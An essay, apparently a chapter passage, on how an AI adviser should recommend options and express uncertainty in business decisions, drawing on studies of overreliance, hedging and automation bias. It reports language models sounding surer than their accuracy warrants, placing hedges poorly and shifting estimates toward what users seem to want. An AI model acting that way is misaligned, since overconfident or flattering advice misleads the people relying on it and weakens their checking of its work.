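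Miller's alternative, which he calls evaluative AI, works like Prudence. The software may narrow the options, and the person then picks which ones to examine and sees the evidence for and against each. This is meant to stop people from fixating on the machine's answer. Miller proposes it for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to think. Most acquisitions and market entries fit that description.

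Experiments have given mixed support to presenting evidence without a recommendation. In *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024), 302 participants judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. Some saw a model's prediction with the evidence behind it, while others saw the evidence for and against all three prices but no prediction. Withholding the prediction cut overreliance from 74% to 53% but raised underreliance from 18% to 24%. Participants' probability estimates were also slightly more accurate without the prediction.

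However, the researchers had picked the houses so that the model was wrong on half of them. In the study, withholding the prediction prevented at most 21 mistakes per 100 cases in which the model was wrong and caused about 7 per 100 in which it was right. With a model that was right more than about three-quarters of the time, withholding the prediction would cause more mistakes than it prevented, unless people used a better model's evidence differently.

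Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no benefit from letting people call up evidence for and against a judgment. His 375 participants estimated whether each of four people earned more than the median. Those who could call up evidence had the worst average score and those who saw the model's estimate had the best, but the differences were not statistically significant. More than a third of those offered evidence did not open all of it. The model was only a little better than unaided participants, so no format could have helped much.

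Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked for a subtler drawback of recommendations. They asked 290 people whether sets of words contained a particular theme, some with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy hardly differed between the groups, but people who received recommendations needed less evidence before they said yes. A board affected in the same way would approve more acquisitions, both good and bad. Whether that is harmful depends on how serious each kind of mistake is and, since participants without AI had been very reluctant to say yes, on how cautious the board already is. A board that rejects every entry with less than an even chance of success, when break-even is 37.5%, could benefit from the shift.

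The main argument for recommending is that the adviser has a view anyway. If it has worked out that the pilot is worth €11.7 million and entering now is worth €6 million, keeping quiet withholds the most useful thing it knows. Its judgement also still influences the decision, because it selects the options and the evidence. Miller's own example, software for diagnosing skin lesions, highlights three of seven possible conditions. In the study by Le and colleagues, the evidence for one house pointed to the wrong price, and all the participants chose that price without any recommendation. Layout can also affect choices. Altinger and colleagues cite a study in which physicians were 11 percentage points less likely to choose aggressive treatments when these shared one line and the preferred treatments each had their own.

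An adviser with a view should usually state it, along with the best evidence against it, because an executive can argue with a recommendation much more easily than with a selection of evidence when she doesn't know what was left out. A study of trainee anaesthetists that Miller describes gives this some support. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind did not do much better. The best reached a conclusion early and then looked for evidence against it. The trainees were testing their own ideas, however, and people may test a machine's less thoroughly. Presenting evidence without a recommendation is better when the adviser has a poor record on that kind of question or has no view.

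### How the stakes change the recommendation

The same 45% chance of success can justify different advice. Suppose the company could withdraw after a failure and lose €5 million in total instead of €30 million. Entering the market would then break even at a 9% chance of success, and even a bad pilot would leave the chance at 17%. The company should enter regardless of the pilot's result, so spending €3 million on the pilot would be a waste. When a company can easily reverse a decision, the adviser should be more willing to recommend acting immediately on weak evidence.

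Now suppose that losing €30 million would bankrupt the company, which its owners value at €200 million. Failure then costs €200 million, and the break-even chance of success rises to 80%. Even a good pilot result would raise the chance of success only to 77%. The adviser should recommend firmly against entry in this form, with or without a pilot, and look for a version that the company could survive, perhaps with a partner who takes on part of the loss. An adviser that calculated only the average profit from the original figures would miss the risk of bankruptcy, so an adviser has to ask how large a loss the company can bear.

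Time pressure reduces the value of waiting for more information. If the pilot takes a year, competitors may enter the market and reduce the gain from success. The pilot is still better than entering now as long as that gain stays above about €34 million. If the adviser expects it to fall below that, it should recommend entering now and say that it would have preferred to wait. It should also ask who set the deadline, since a date set by the seller's bank may be negotiable.

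Disagreements about values are harder, because no pilot can resolve them. *A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models* (2026) discusses whether a company should prioritize profit or employee well-being. The question doesn't say how much weight each should get, so any single answer relies on weights the user never chose. The paper concludes that a refusal or a conditional answer may be correct and need not be evasive.

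Often the adviser can also work out where its advice would change. Suppose entering the market means closing an older product line and cutting 250 jobs, and the figures already include severance pay. After the pilot, the company has a 47% chance of entering. The pilot is therefore worth running only if the board values the harm from the job losses at less than 11.7 / 0.47 = €24.9 million, or about €100,000 per job. Some directors will object to putting a price on jobs, and the adviser shouldn't insist on it. But the others can now see whether they disagree about the market or about the jobs. If they disagree about the jobs, the recommendation should be conditional. The *UK clinical guideline for the prevention and treatment of osteoporosis* likewise treats varied or uncertain values as a reason for a conditional recommendation.

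### Compromise options

When directors disagree, someone will usually suggest a middle option, which has an appeal unrelated to its merits. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes the compromise effect, in which people like an option more once a third choice makes it look like the middle one. Language models may share this tendency. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports strong signs of it when GPT-4 chose between job candidates. GPT-4 is very old now, but newer models tend to recommend both of two opposed strategies, which suggests that the problem remains.

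An adviser should therefore evaluate a compromise in the same way as every other option. Suppose one group of directors wants to enter the market, another wants to stay out, and the chair proposes entering at half the size. The company would still need the licences, the warehouse and the local managers, so success would gain only €20 million and failure would still lose €18 million. At a 45% chance of success, the expected value is 0.45 × 20 − 0.55 × 18 = −€0.9 million. Half-size entry is therefore worse than both full entry and staying out, even though it looks cautious. It could still be justified if the company couldn't survive the larger loss, or if the smaller entry would show whether to invest the rest.

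Directors may also agree to the pilot just because it is a halfway option. Its only value is the chance that a bad result will stop the company from entering. Before the chief executive spends the €3 million, the adviser should ask her what result would make her stay out. If she would enter regardless, the pilot only reduces the expected gain from €6 million to €3 million.

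## Stating uncertainty so that it is understood

An adviser that recommends the pilot also has to tell the chief executive that full entry has only a 45% chance of success. She might take the estimate as a sign of weak judgement and listen instead to a banker who sounds certain. Honesty about uncertainty could then lead to a worse decision.

### Whether admitting doubt costs influence

People often treat confidence as a sign of knowledge, a habit psychologists call the confidence heuristic. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004), college students compared two fictional financial advisers who judged how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident one, and the later experiments showed that an adviser's confidence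 affected how much students thought the adviser knew.

Treating confidence as a sign of knowledge is often a reasonable shortcut between people, because those who know the answer tend to sound surer than those who don't. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) tested whether knowledge makes people more confident and whether that confidence makes them more persuasive. *Confused about who to believe when information clashes*, the researchers' article for The Conversation, reports that the shortcut worked as well over instant messaging as face to face, which surprised them because text carries no tone of voice or eye contact. A chatbot's wording may therefore be enough to make people rely on the same shortcut.

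Judging advice by the adviser's confidence fails when advisers sound surer than they should. In *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013), participants guessed strangers' weights from photographs, with help from a fictional adviser who was either about 95% or about 30% confident. When participants learned the true weights, they gave low credibility ratings to advisers who had been confident and wrong. But in a second study, where feedback was missing or cost money, confident advisers were more influential regardless of accuracy. Participants were also less interested in buying an adviser's record when the adviser sounded confident. *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) likewise found that a mistake may damage a confident witness more than a hesitant one, but only if somebody notices the mistake.

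An executive entering a market gets little feedback, so a model that exaggerated its confidence would probably gain influence over her and make her less inclined to check its advice. The extra influence would be just as strong when the model was wrong.

An adviser can admit that the future is uncertain and still sound competent. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 participants received advice about an uncertain event. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but did not mind advisers who gave a range or a probability, or who said that one outcome was more likely than another. When choosing between two advisers, they more often picked the one whose advice was uncertain. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* mentions as an exception that participants disliked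 it when a confident-seeming adviser added "probably".

An adviser can state uncertainty about a market confidently by giving a probability, such as "Entry has a 45% chance of success." Saying only "I'm not sure about this market" suggests that the adviser hasn't done the work.

A later paper by the same researchers, *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice...* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023), measured whether people follow such advice. In its 12 studies, 17,615 participants made predictions, mostly about sports results, and then saw an adviser's best guess. Some also saw a range, such as a 75% chance that two teams would score between 30 and 60 points in total. In the sports studies, people chose the adviser's forecast over their own about 3 percentage points more often when it came with a range. The adviser was a statistical model in most of the studies, which makes the result more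 relevant to AI than most research on advice.

However, a range had much the same effect when the advice was random, and its width made no difference. People seem to like ranges without reading them very closely. The reason to give a range is that it is true, and these studies suggest that giving one does not reduce the adviser's influence.

Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people who score well on a test of reflective thinking tend to take high confidence as a sign of incompetence, unless the situation looks certain. People also saw more expertise in advisers whose confidence varied from one prediction to the next. A well-calibrated adviser's confidence will vary in this way naturally. For example, it might be 95% sure that the company will get its import licence but only 45% sure that entry will succeed.

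### Words, numbers and ranges

People disagree about how much certainty ordinary phrases convey, so they may misunderstand an adviser who says that entry is "unlikely" to succeed without giving a number. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) reports a study in which three people per language rated the certainty of phrases such as "I think it's" and "I am 100% sure it is" on a seven-point scale. The researchers then grouped the ratings into weak, moderate and strong certainty. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement among the raters was 0.45 in English and 0.26 in Mandarin, even though the researchers had picked people who did well on a trial run.

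One remedy is to fix what the words mean. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, does this in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive usually known as ICD 203. Analysts have to use this scale or an equivalent set of terms:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
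| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

A fixed scale helps only readers who know it, and an executive talking to a chatbot probably doesn't. Even if she did, "unlikely" would be too vague for deciding whether to enter now. It covers both a 20% chance of success, at which entry loses €14 million on average using the earlier figures, and a 45% chance, at which entry gains €6 million. The word is precise enough for deciding whether to run the pilot first, because the pilot is the best option across that whole range. The adviser should therefore give a number whenever two probabilities that fit the same word would lead to different decisions. Otherwise it can use the word, which is easier to read.

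Verbal forecasts also mislead people who consult several advisers. *Combining probability forecasts* (Mislavsky, 2019) found that people average numerical forecasts but treat agreement between verbal ones as a reason for more confidence. If a bank and an AI model each put the chance of success at 60%, an executive will tend to conclude that it is about 60%. If both say "likely", she may conclude that success is very likely. That would be reasonable if the two had independent evidence, but they probably used the same market study.

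The main objection to numbers is that they can look more exact than they are. "45%" may be little more than a careful guess, and "44.7%" would be absurdly precise from an adviser whose estimate moves by ten points when it answers the same question again. Using words instead would hide the imprecision without reducing it. Rounding to the nearest 5% helps, and so does explaining where the number came from.

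Language models may be least likely to give numbers when the numbers matter most, such as when a chief executive is worried about bankruptcy. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites work by Jackson and colleagues, who found that models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious.

### Separating the odds from the evidence

A single new fact could greatly change an estimated 45% chance of success based on one survey, but would hardly change the same estimate based on forty similar market entries. ICD 203 therefore distinguishes the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for that judgement. It forbids analysts to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because statements such as "we have low confidence that entry is likely to succeed" are hard to understand.

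The rule has a gap. According to a research paper from National Intelligence University, the directive never defined its levels of confidence, so analysts and agencies have used them inconsistently. An executive would have even less idea what an AI model meant by "moderate confidence". It is better to describe the evidence and say how far the estimate could move. For example, the adviser might write: "I put the chance of success at 45%. That comes mainly from one survey of shop owners, and better evidence could move it to anywhere between 30% and 60%." (Gaertig and Simmons tested ranges around quantities such as points scored. How people read a range around a probability is a separate question, so the adviser should explain it in words, as here.)

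ICD 203 also tells analysts to put the main message first, explain what follows if an important assumption is wrong, and name signs that would change their judgement. It says they should not avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong. An AI adviser could adopt all of this with little change. These signs are especially useful to an executive because she will keep learning about the market after the conversation ends. If she knows that the advice depends on shops reordering, she can tell whether a disappointing first month matters.

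Unlike intelligence analysts, however, a business adviser usually recommends an option. The adviser should therefore say what would change the recommendation, which is often much less than what would change the estimate. If new evidence moved the chance of success from 45% to 52%, the pilot would still be the best choice, and the executive wouldn't need to spend time on that evidence.

### How well a model's wording matches its mistakes

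The confidence heuristic is safe with a language model only if the model sounds less sure when it is more likely to be wrong. At present, how sure a model sounds is only weakly related to whether it is right. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged in 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones. A reader who relied on the strength of the wording to tell wrong answers from right ones would have succeeded about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

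Leaving out a hedge also affects how much people rely on an answer. Rathi and colleagues note that people rely on plain statements from a model even more than on strongly worded ones. Readers may therefore rely on "The market will grow by 8% a year" as much as on "The market will definitely grow by 8% a year".

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley studied how hedges affect people's decisions in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026). In earlier sessions of a puzzle game, a person had described a piece and the model GPT-4.1 had picked one from a set of similar-looking pieces, but the person couldn't see which. The researchers showed recordings of these exchanges to 210 people in Britain, who decided whether to accept each choice or do something else, such as asking the model to check. About 36% of the choices were right.

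Each participant saw one of five versions:

| What participants saw | Accepted right choices | Accepted wrong choices |
|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message plus a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, plus hedges on wrong choices only | 74% | 36% |
| Description, plus hedges where the model was unsure | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and the puzzle board itself | 65% | 30% |

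People who saw only GPT-4.1's original message could not tell right choices from wrong ones, and on average they rated a choice as 78% likely to be correct. When the researchers separately asked the model how sure it was, across a larger set of choices, its average confidence was 55%, and 53% of the choices were right. The model could therefore estimate its overall accuracy fairly well, but its messages didn't convey that estimate. The title of a 2025 paper by Steyvers and colleagues, *What large language models know and what people think they know*, describes this gap well.

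The precise description prevented many mistakes without expressing any doubt, because people could compare it with what they had asked for. An adviser can do the same for an executive by stating what it took "success" to mean and which competitors it counted. Models rarely state such assumptions unprompted. When questions in *Wrong with Confidence* left out necessary information, only 6% of the attempted answers stated an assumption or noted the omission.

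### Why hedges have to be accurate

To test how much well-placed hedges could help, the researchers added hedges to about half of the wrong choices and none of the right ones. Acceptance of the hedged choices fell from 59% to 34%. Acceptance of the right choices fell only from 79% to 74%, which could be chance. No adviser can place hedges this well, because an adviser that knew which of its claims were wrong would correct them.

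The version with the model's own hedges is more realistic. It added a hedge whenever a separate estimate by GPT-4.1 showed uncertainty above a set threshold. About 64% of all the choices were wrong, compared with 69% of the hedged ones, so hedging at random would have done nearly as well. Among the hedged choices, acceptance fell from 57% to 41% when the choice was wrong and from 87% to 49% when it was right.

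Of every 100 such hedges, 69 fall on wrong choices and 31 on right ones. The hedges therefore prevent people from accepting about 11 wrong choices (69 × 0.16) but cause them to reject about 12 right ones (31 × 0.38). People became more cautious, but their decisions got no better. When the model failed to hedge a wrong choice, people accepted it slightly more often (62%, up from 56%), perhaps because they took the missing hedge as reassurance.

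These figures are rough. The model wrongly hedged only 13 right choices, and the fall in acceptance of wrong choices could be due to chance. Participants were judging recordings of a puzzle, with nothing at stake. Still, hedging a sound claim can do harm. If the adviser casts doubt on solid evidence that the company will get its import licence, the chief executive may spend weeks on a problem that doesn't exist.

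The puzzle study also shows when a model can misjudge its own uncertainty. When instructions became vaguer, the models' stated uncertainty rose along with their errors. But when the researchers added pieces that closely resembled the right one, errors rose from 19% to 50%, often because the models chose a lookalike, while stated uncertainty hardly changed. An adviser estimating demand in one country from sales in a neighbouring one could make the same kind of mistake, and it would not be able to detect the mistake from how confident it felt.

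To decide where to hedge, a model therefore needs to do more than ask itself once how sure it is. Its earlier checks on its own reasoning, such as looking for the evidence behind each causal claim, should give it a better idea of which claims are weak. None of these studies tested whether hedges placed this way improve decisions, but the executive can at least examine the reason for each one.

### Attaching doubt to the right claim

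Much of the earlier research on language models, including a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues, put a single hedge on the whole answer. According to the summary of that study in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), people relied less on wrong answers when the model began with "I'm not sure, but...", and an impersonal phrase had less effect. This fits Gaertig and Simmons's finding that people think less of advisers who say they are "not sure". The phrase works by lowering people's opinion of the answer, which helps only if that lower opinion is warranted. An AI adviser should save it for particular claims that it has real trouble judging.

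A long answer usually contains both strong and weak claims, so a single hedge at the top will be wrong about some of them. Villavicencio and colleagues tested showing uncertainty at three levels of detail. Their 192 participants, none of whom worked in medicine, each answered eight hard medical questions with help from an AI model that was wrong on half of them. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each step of the reasoning, a third saw uncertain words highlighted in red, and a fourth saw no uncertainty information. Everyone could follow links or search the web before answering.

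Showing uncertainty in finer detail did not make people more careful. People who saw highlighted words agreed with the AI more often than those who saw no uncertainty (73% compared with 67%). Those who saw a score for each step checked less, clicking links on 32% of questions rather than 56% and searching the web on 25% rather than 34%. They also became less confident in their own answers, as did people who saw one score for the whole answer. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no significant differences.

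The step-by-step scores came with a diagram of the argument, which could easily have made readers feel that the checking was already done. The three displays looked very different, so we can't tell from the results how much of the effect was due to the level of detail and how much to the design. But the results are a good reason not to put a percentage beside every sentence of a board paper. The model produced the scores itself, and the researchers point out that such scores are often too high.

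It seems more useful to pick out the few doubtful claims that matter and explain them. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does roughly this, selecting the parts of a long answer that most need attention, explaining why each is doubtful and suggesting what the reader could do about it. Eighteen people used both this system and ordinary confidence markings to check long answers with limited effort. They were more efficient with U-Lens and found the work less demanding. The sample was very small, but the result makes sense, since readers can't tell from a confidence score alone what might be wrong.

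In the market-entry case, if the adviser's doubt comes from the claim about demand, it should state the doubt with that claim. If it writes "Demand may be lower than the survey suggests, because the shop owners didn't have to place orders," the chief executive knows what to look into. "There is some uncertainty in this analysis" would also be true, but she couldn't act on it.

### Why blanket disclaimers fail

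A warning that appears on every answer can't help anyone tell a good answer from a bad one. Villavicencio and colleagues note that the major AI services all warn users to check for mistakes, and that users often accept wrong answers anyway.

A study by Rathi and colleagues suggests that hedges can also lose their force through overuse. They first had three models answer thousands of exam questions in five languages and include a phrase expressing certainty or doubt in each answer. GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese than in English, which matches how Japanese speakers write. Bilingual participants then saw hard geography questions with only the opening of a model's answer, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the model or look the answer up.

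The same people were more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese than in English. They also relied on 79% of strongly worded answers in Japanese, compared with 66% in English. Since 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded Japanese answers were wrong, the researchers estimated a 12% chance that someone would rely on a wrong one, compared with 7% in English. More hedging had therefore not made Japanese readers safer. (The estimate multiplies error rates on exam questions by reliance on geography questions, and GPT-4o is now very old, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern.)

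An executive who reads "these projections are subject to uncertainty" under every answer will presumably learn to skip it, and may then also skip a warning that matters. If the company's lawyers require a general notice, it can go on the screen around the advice. The advice itself should mention only doubts that apply to the decision at hand.

### Two paragraphs rewritten

Here is an overconfident answer to the question of whether to enter the market:

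> Entering this market is the right move. Demand is strong, competitors are slow, and the business will gain €50 million. You should commit now, before anyone else does.

The €50 million is what the company gains if entry succeeds, which is less likely than failure. "Demand is strong" turns a survey into a fact, and the call to commit now leaves out the pilot. A better version would be:

> I recommend running the €3 million pilot in one city before deciding on full entry. I put the chance that full entry succeeds at 45%. I am least sure about demand, because the estimate relies on a survey of shop owners who didn't have to place orders. Better evidence could move the 45% to anywhere between 30% and 60%, but the pilot is the best choice across that whole range. I would instead recommend entering now if waiting for the pilot let competitors in and cut the gain from success below about €34 million.

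The new version gives a number for the chance of success because the decision to enter or stay out depends on it. It leaves out uncertainty about smaller matters, such as the warehouse rent, because no likely rent would change the advice.

The chief executive might then ask how far she can trust the pilot. An overhedged answer would look like this:

> It is important to note that pilot results may not always be representative and could vary depending on a range of factors. A positive outcome might suggest some potential, although caution would be advisable. This analysis is for information only, and you may wish to consult a qualified professional.

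She could read this several times and still not know what result should stop her from entering. The rewritten version commits to a test and puts the doubt on the one figure that needs it:

> I recommend entering if at least 60% of the pilot shops reorder within three months, and otherwise staying out. A good result would raise the chance of success from 45% to about 77%, and a bad one would lower it to about 17%. Those figures assume that the pilot's result is correct 80% of the time, but I'm not sure about that because I have no record of similar pilots to compare it with. If the true figure is below about 65%, you would do better to enter now. Choosing your best city or sales team would make the pilot less reliable, so I suggest using typical ones.

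The adviser says "I'm not sure" once, about a number it can't support well. This may make it a little less credible on that point, which is appropriate. In the next two sentences, the adviser tells the chief executive why the uncertainty matters and what she can do about it.

Both rewritten answers are longer than the originals, and a busy executive may want a shorter one. If she has time for only one sentence, the adviser could write, "Run the pilot first, because full entry is slightly more likely to fail than to succeed."

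## Getting the decision-maker to check the advice

If the adviser states its doubts clearly, the chief executive knows what to check, but she still has to check it. After months of good advice, she may read the recommendation, see nothing wrong with it and send it to the board.

Psychologists call this automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing other evidence. This bias leads people to make errors of commission, when they follow a machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem because the machine didn't mention it. Suppose the two hospital groups can cancel their contracts if the Polish distributor changes hands. If the adviser misreads the contracts and says they can't, and the board buys as a result, that is an error of commission. If the adviser never mentions cancellation and nobody thinks to check, that is an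 error of omission. Errors of omission are harder to catch because the board has no claim to doubt.

### Automation bias in cockpits and clinics

Much of the early research used flight simulators. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges were always right.

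Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed only 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. On average they underestimated its accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when it was right 94% of the time. Evidently, people can know that an adviser makes mistakes and still not look for them.

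The aid still did more good than harm. Students with the aid responded correctly to 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. An adviser can therefore be well worth having even if its advice needs checking.

Expertise only partly protects people from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Part of each gap comes from the help that the right suggestions gave. The ten correct suggestions at the start may have made the radiologists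 less careful, since people tend to watch a system less closely as they come to trust it. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this tendency, known as complacency, in 2010.

Language models produce the same bias. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomized trial in which physicians who used a model for diagnosis showed this bias.

### How often people follow a wrong language model

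*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) measured how much harm a language model can do when it is wrong. In three experiments, 1,372 people answered seven questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly told it to give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short justification.

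The table shows the share of questions that people answered correctly in the first and third experiments. In the third, some participants earned money for correct answers and learned after each question whether they had been right.

| | No AI | AI gave the right answer | AI gave the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Experiment 3: no incentives or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
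| Experiment 3: incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and fell by about 14 when it was wrong. Participants consulted the chatbot on only about half of the questions, so these averages include many answers given without its advice. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 80% of the time. People with access to the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77%, compared with 65% for those without it). Those who happened to get more wrong advice were not significantly less confident.

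On these figures, a chatbot that was right more than about 36% of the time would improve people's average accuracy even if they checked it no more carefully than this. A good adviser should be right much more often than that, so an executive who refused to use one for fear of automation bias would probably make worse decisions. If she does use one, checking its advice more carefully can recover the accuracy she would lose when it is wrong.

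Incentives and feedback raised the share of wrong answers that people rejected from 20% to 42%. But they improved people's unaided answers even more, so wrong advice now lowered accuracy by about 19 points instead of 12. (The comparison is rough, because each participant answered only one question without the AI.) The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the feedback. This matters for an executive, who has plenty at stake but gets almost no quick feedback on her large decisions.

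### Losing "I don't know"

Sometimes the right answer is that nobody knows enough yet. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro asked people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film. Everyone could decline to answer. Some could also ask an AI model, which the researchers had chosen because it almost always got these questions wrong.

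In one experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with only 3% for people who could consult it. The first version of the experiment found a similar fall, from 36% to 6%. Across the later experiments, when nothing was at stake, people without the AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with it got 9.2%. Some of the people with the AI must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out.

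In the first results, participants lost nothing by passing on a wrong guess from the AI, so those results could mean very little. The later experiments addressed this by paying some participants 10 cents for each right answer, taking 10 cents for each wrong one, and leaving their money alone if they declined to answer. Under that rule, it makes sense to answer only if you are more than 50% sure. In the experiment that measured confidence, people with the AI were 73.5% confident on average, so answering was reasonable given what they believed. But the AI had made them too confident. They were right only 17% of the time, which works out at an average loss of about 6 cents a question under the payment rule, compared with about 1 cent for people without the AI.

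The researchers deliberately picked a bad model, so these numbers don't show how much harm an ordinary adviser does. The stakes were also tiny, and people may decline more often when their AI is usually right and they have learned where it fails. The result is still a worry for anyone advising on a market entry. Companies run pilots when they recognize that they don't know yet, and a fluent estimate of demand could make a board feel that it already knows.

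### Managers forecasting Nvidia's share price

In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (2025), Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders had about 300 managers and executives forecast Nvidia's share price. *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) describes the procedure. Participants saw a chart of the recent price and privately forecast the price one month ahead. Half then discussed the question in small groups without AI, while the rest consulted ChatGPT without talking to anyone. Everyone then forecast again.

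People who used ChatGPT raised their forecasts by an average of $5.11, while those who talked to peers lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT group's second forecasts turned out less accurate than their first, and the peer group's turned out more accurate. The ChatGPT group also became more likely to give forecasts with decimals, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence.

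The finding about accuracy is less reliable than the finding about optimism, because it depends on how one company's shares moved over short periods. If the price had risen faster, the same optimistic forecasts would have been more accurate. The finding about optimism depends only on how 300 people changed their minds. Biases in language models could explain that optimism. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that language models' forecasts extend recent share-price trends too far, overestimate returns and give ranges that are too narrow. Nvidia's shares had risen steeply, so a model with these biases would tend to push people's forecasts up.

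ChatGPT had no current market data in the experiment, and models have improved a great deal since, so a newer one might give better forecasts. But nothing in the experiment suggests that executives would check its forecasts any more carefully.

### Why an explanation can make things worse

Experiments have had disappointing results when an AI adviser explains its reasoning to help people spot bad arguments. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) summarizes earlier work in which explanations made people rely more on AI without making the person and the AI together more accurate than either alone.

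A language model can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. Readers who don't examine the explanation tend to take its presence as a sign that the answer is sound, so it helps wrong advice as much as right advice. For example, Jones and colleagues' assistant was far more persuasive when it argued for a wrong answer than when it simply stated one.

An explanation helps if checking it takes much less work than solving the problem. If the adviser writes "The purchase pays for itself in four years because it adds €10 million a year to cash flow," the chief executive can check the €10 million figure. "The purchase pays for itself because of strong strategic alignment" may make her feel better informed without giving her anything to check. But even an easy check helps only if the decision-maker does it. Anyone can test the 10-cent answer by adding up the two prices, yet Shaw and Nave's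 participants accepted most of the wrong answers they were given.

### Recording a view first, then pausing

An easy way to make an executive think for herself is to ask for her view before she sees the advice. She writes down what she would do, how likely she thinks it is to work, and her main reason.

If the decision-maker records her own estimate before seeing the advice, she can later check how far it has moved and ask why. If her estimate of the chance of a four-year payback has risen from 50% to 70% and she can't name a fact she didn't know before, the adviser's fluency probably persuaded her. Recording an estimate won't prevent this by itself. The managers in the Nvidia experiment recorded a private forecast first, and ChatGPT still made them more optimistic.

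A decision-maker who writes down her own estimate may find it harder to abandon, and people already tend to give good advice too little weight. She should keep the estimate private so that she doesn't have to defend it to colleagues. She should also keep it from the model until the model has answered, because models shift their estimates towards what the user seems to want. Software could store her estimate without passing it on.

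A related idea is to hold the answer back briefly. Researchers call designs that make people think before they see or accept an AI's answer cognitive forcing. According to Biswas and Lin's summary, such designs may reduce overreliance, but they require more effort from people.

Weaker versions, such as making people ask for the advice, seem to do little. With no money at stake, Marcoccia and colleagues' participants declined to answer 2% of the time when they had to request the AI's answer and 1% when it appeared automatically. Extra time doesn't seem to help much either. When Shaw and Nave gave some people 30 seconds per question and others as long as they liked, the two groups followed wrong advice about equally often (72% and 75%). A pause is probably worth having only if the executive has something useful to do in it, such as writing down her own estimate.

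Reminders worked no better. In a second experiment, Skitka added the word "Verify" to the aid's instructions for some students and told others in training that they must verify every instruction, but neither made a detectable difference. Explaining the two kinds of error and how to avoid them cut errors of commission from 3.8 to 2.6 out of a possible six, but had no effect on errors of omission. A ten-minute briefing for a board is therefore worth giving, though it is unlikely to help members notice what the adviser left out.

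### Sources and claims that someone can check

Chatbots often mention evidence without making it easy to find. Biswas and Lin studied 489,283 exchanges from two public collections of chatbot conversations. Of the answers that users could have checked, about 32% appealed to research, reports, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The share with a usable source is probably higher, because the saved records don't include every link that users saw.

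Users questioned or disputed 28.7% of these answers. In some cases they asked the chatbot for a source or whether it was sure, which meant relying on the same system to check its own claim. They may also have checked elsewhere, but the records include only what they typed. Statements of uncertainty came more often before a request for support than before a disagreement. The association was small, but stating uncertainty at the right point may encourage users to check.

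In the experiments that Biswas and Lin summarize, access to sources sometimes helped people identify wrong answers, but citations could also increase trust in claims that the sources barely supported. A board paper with many footnotes may look so thorough that directors don't check the sources.

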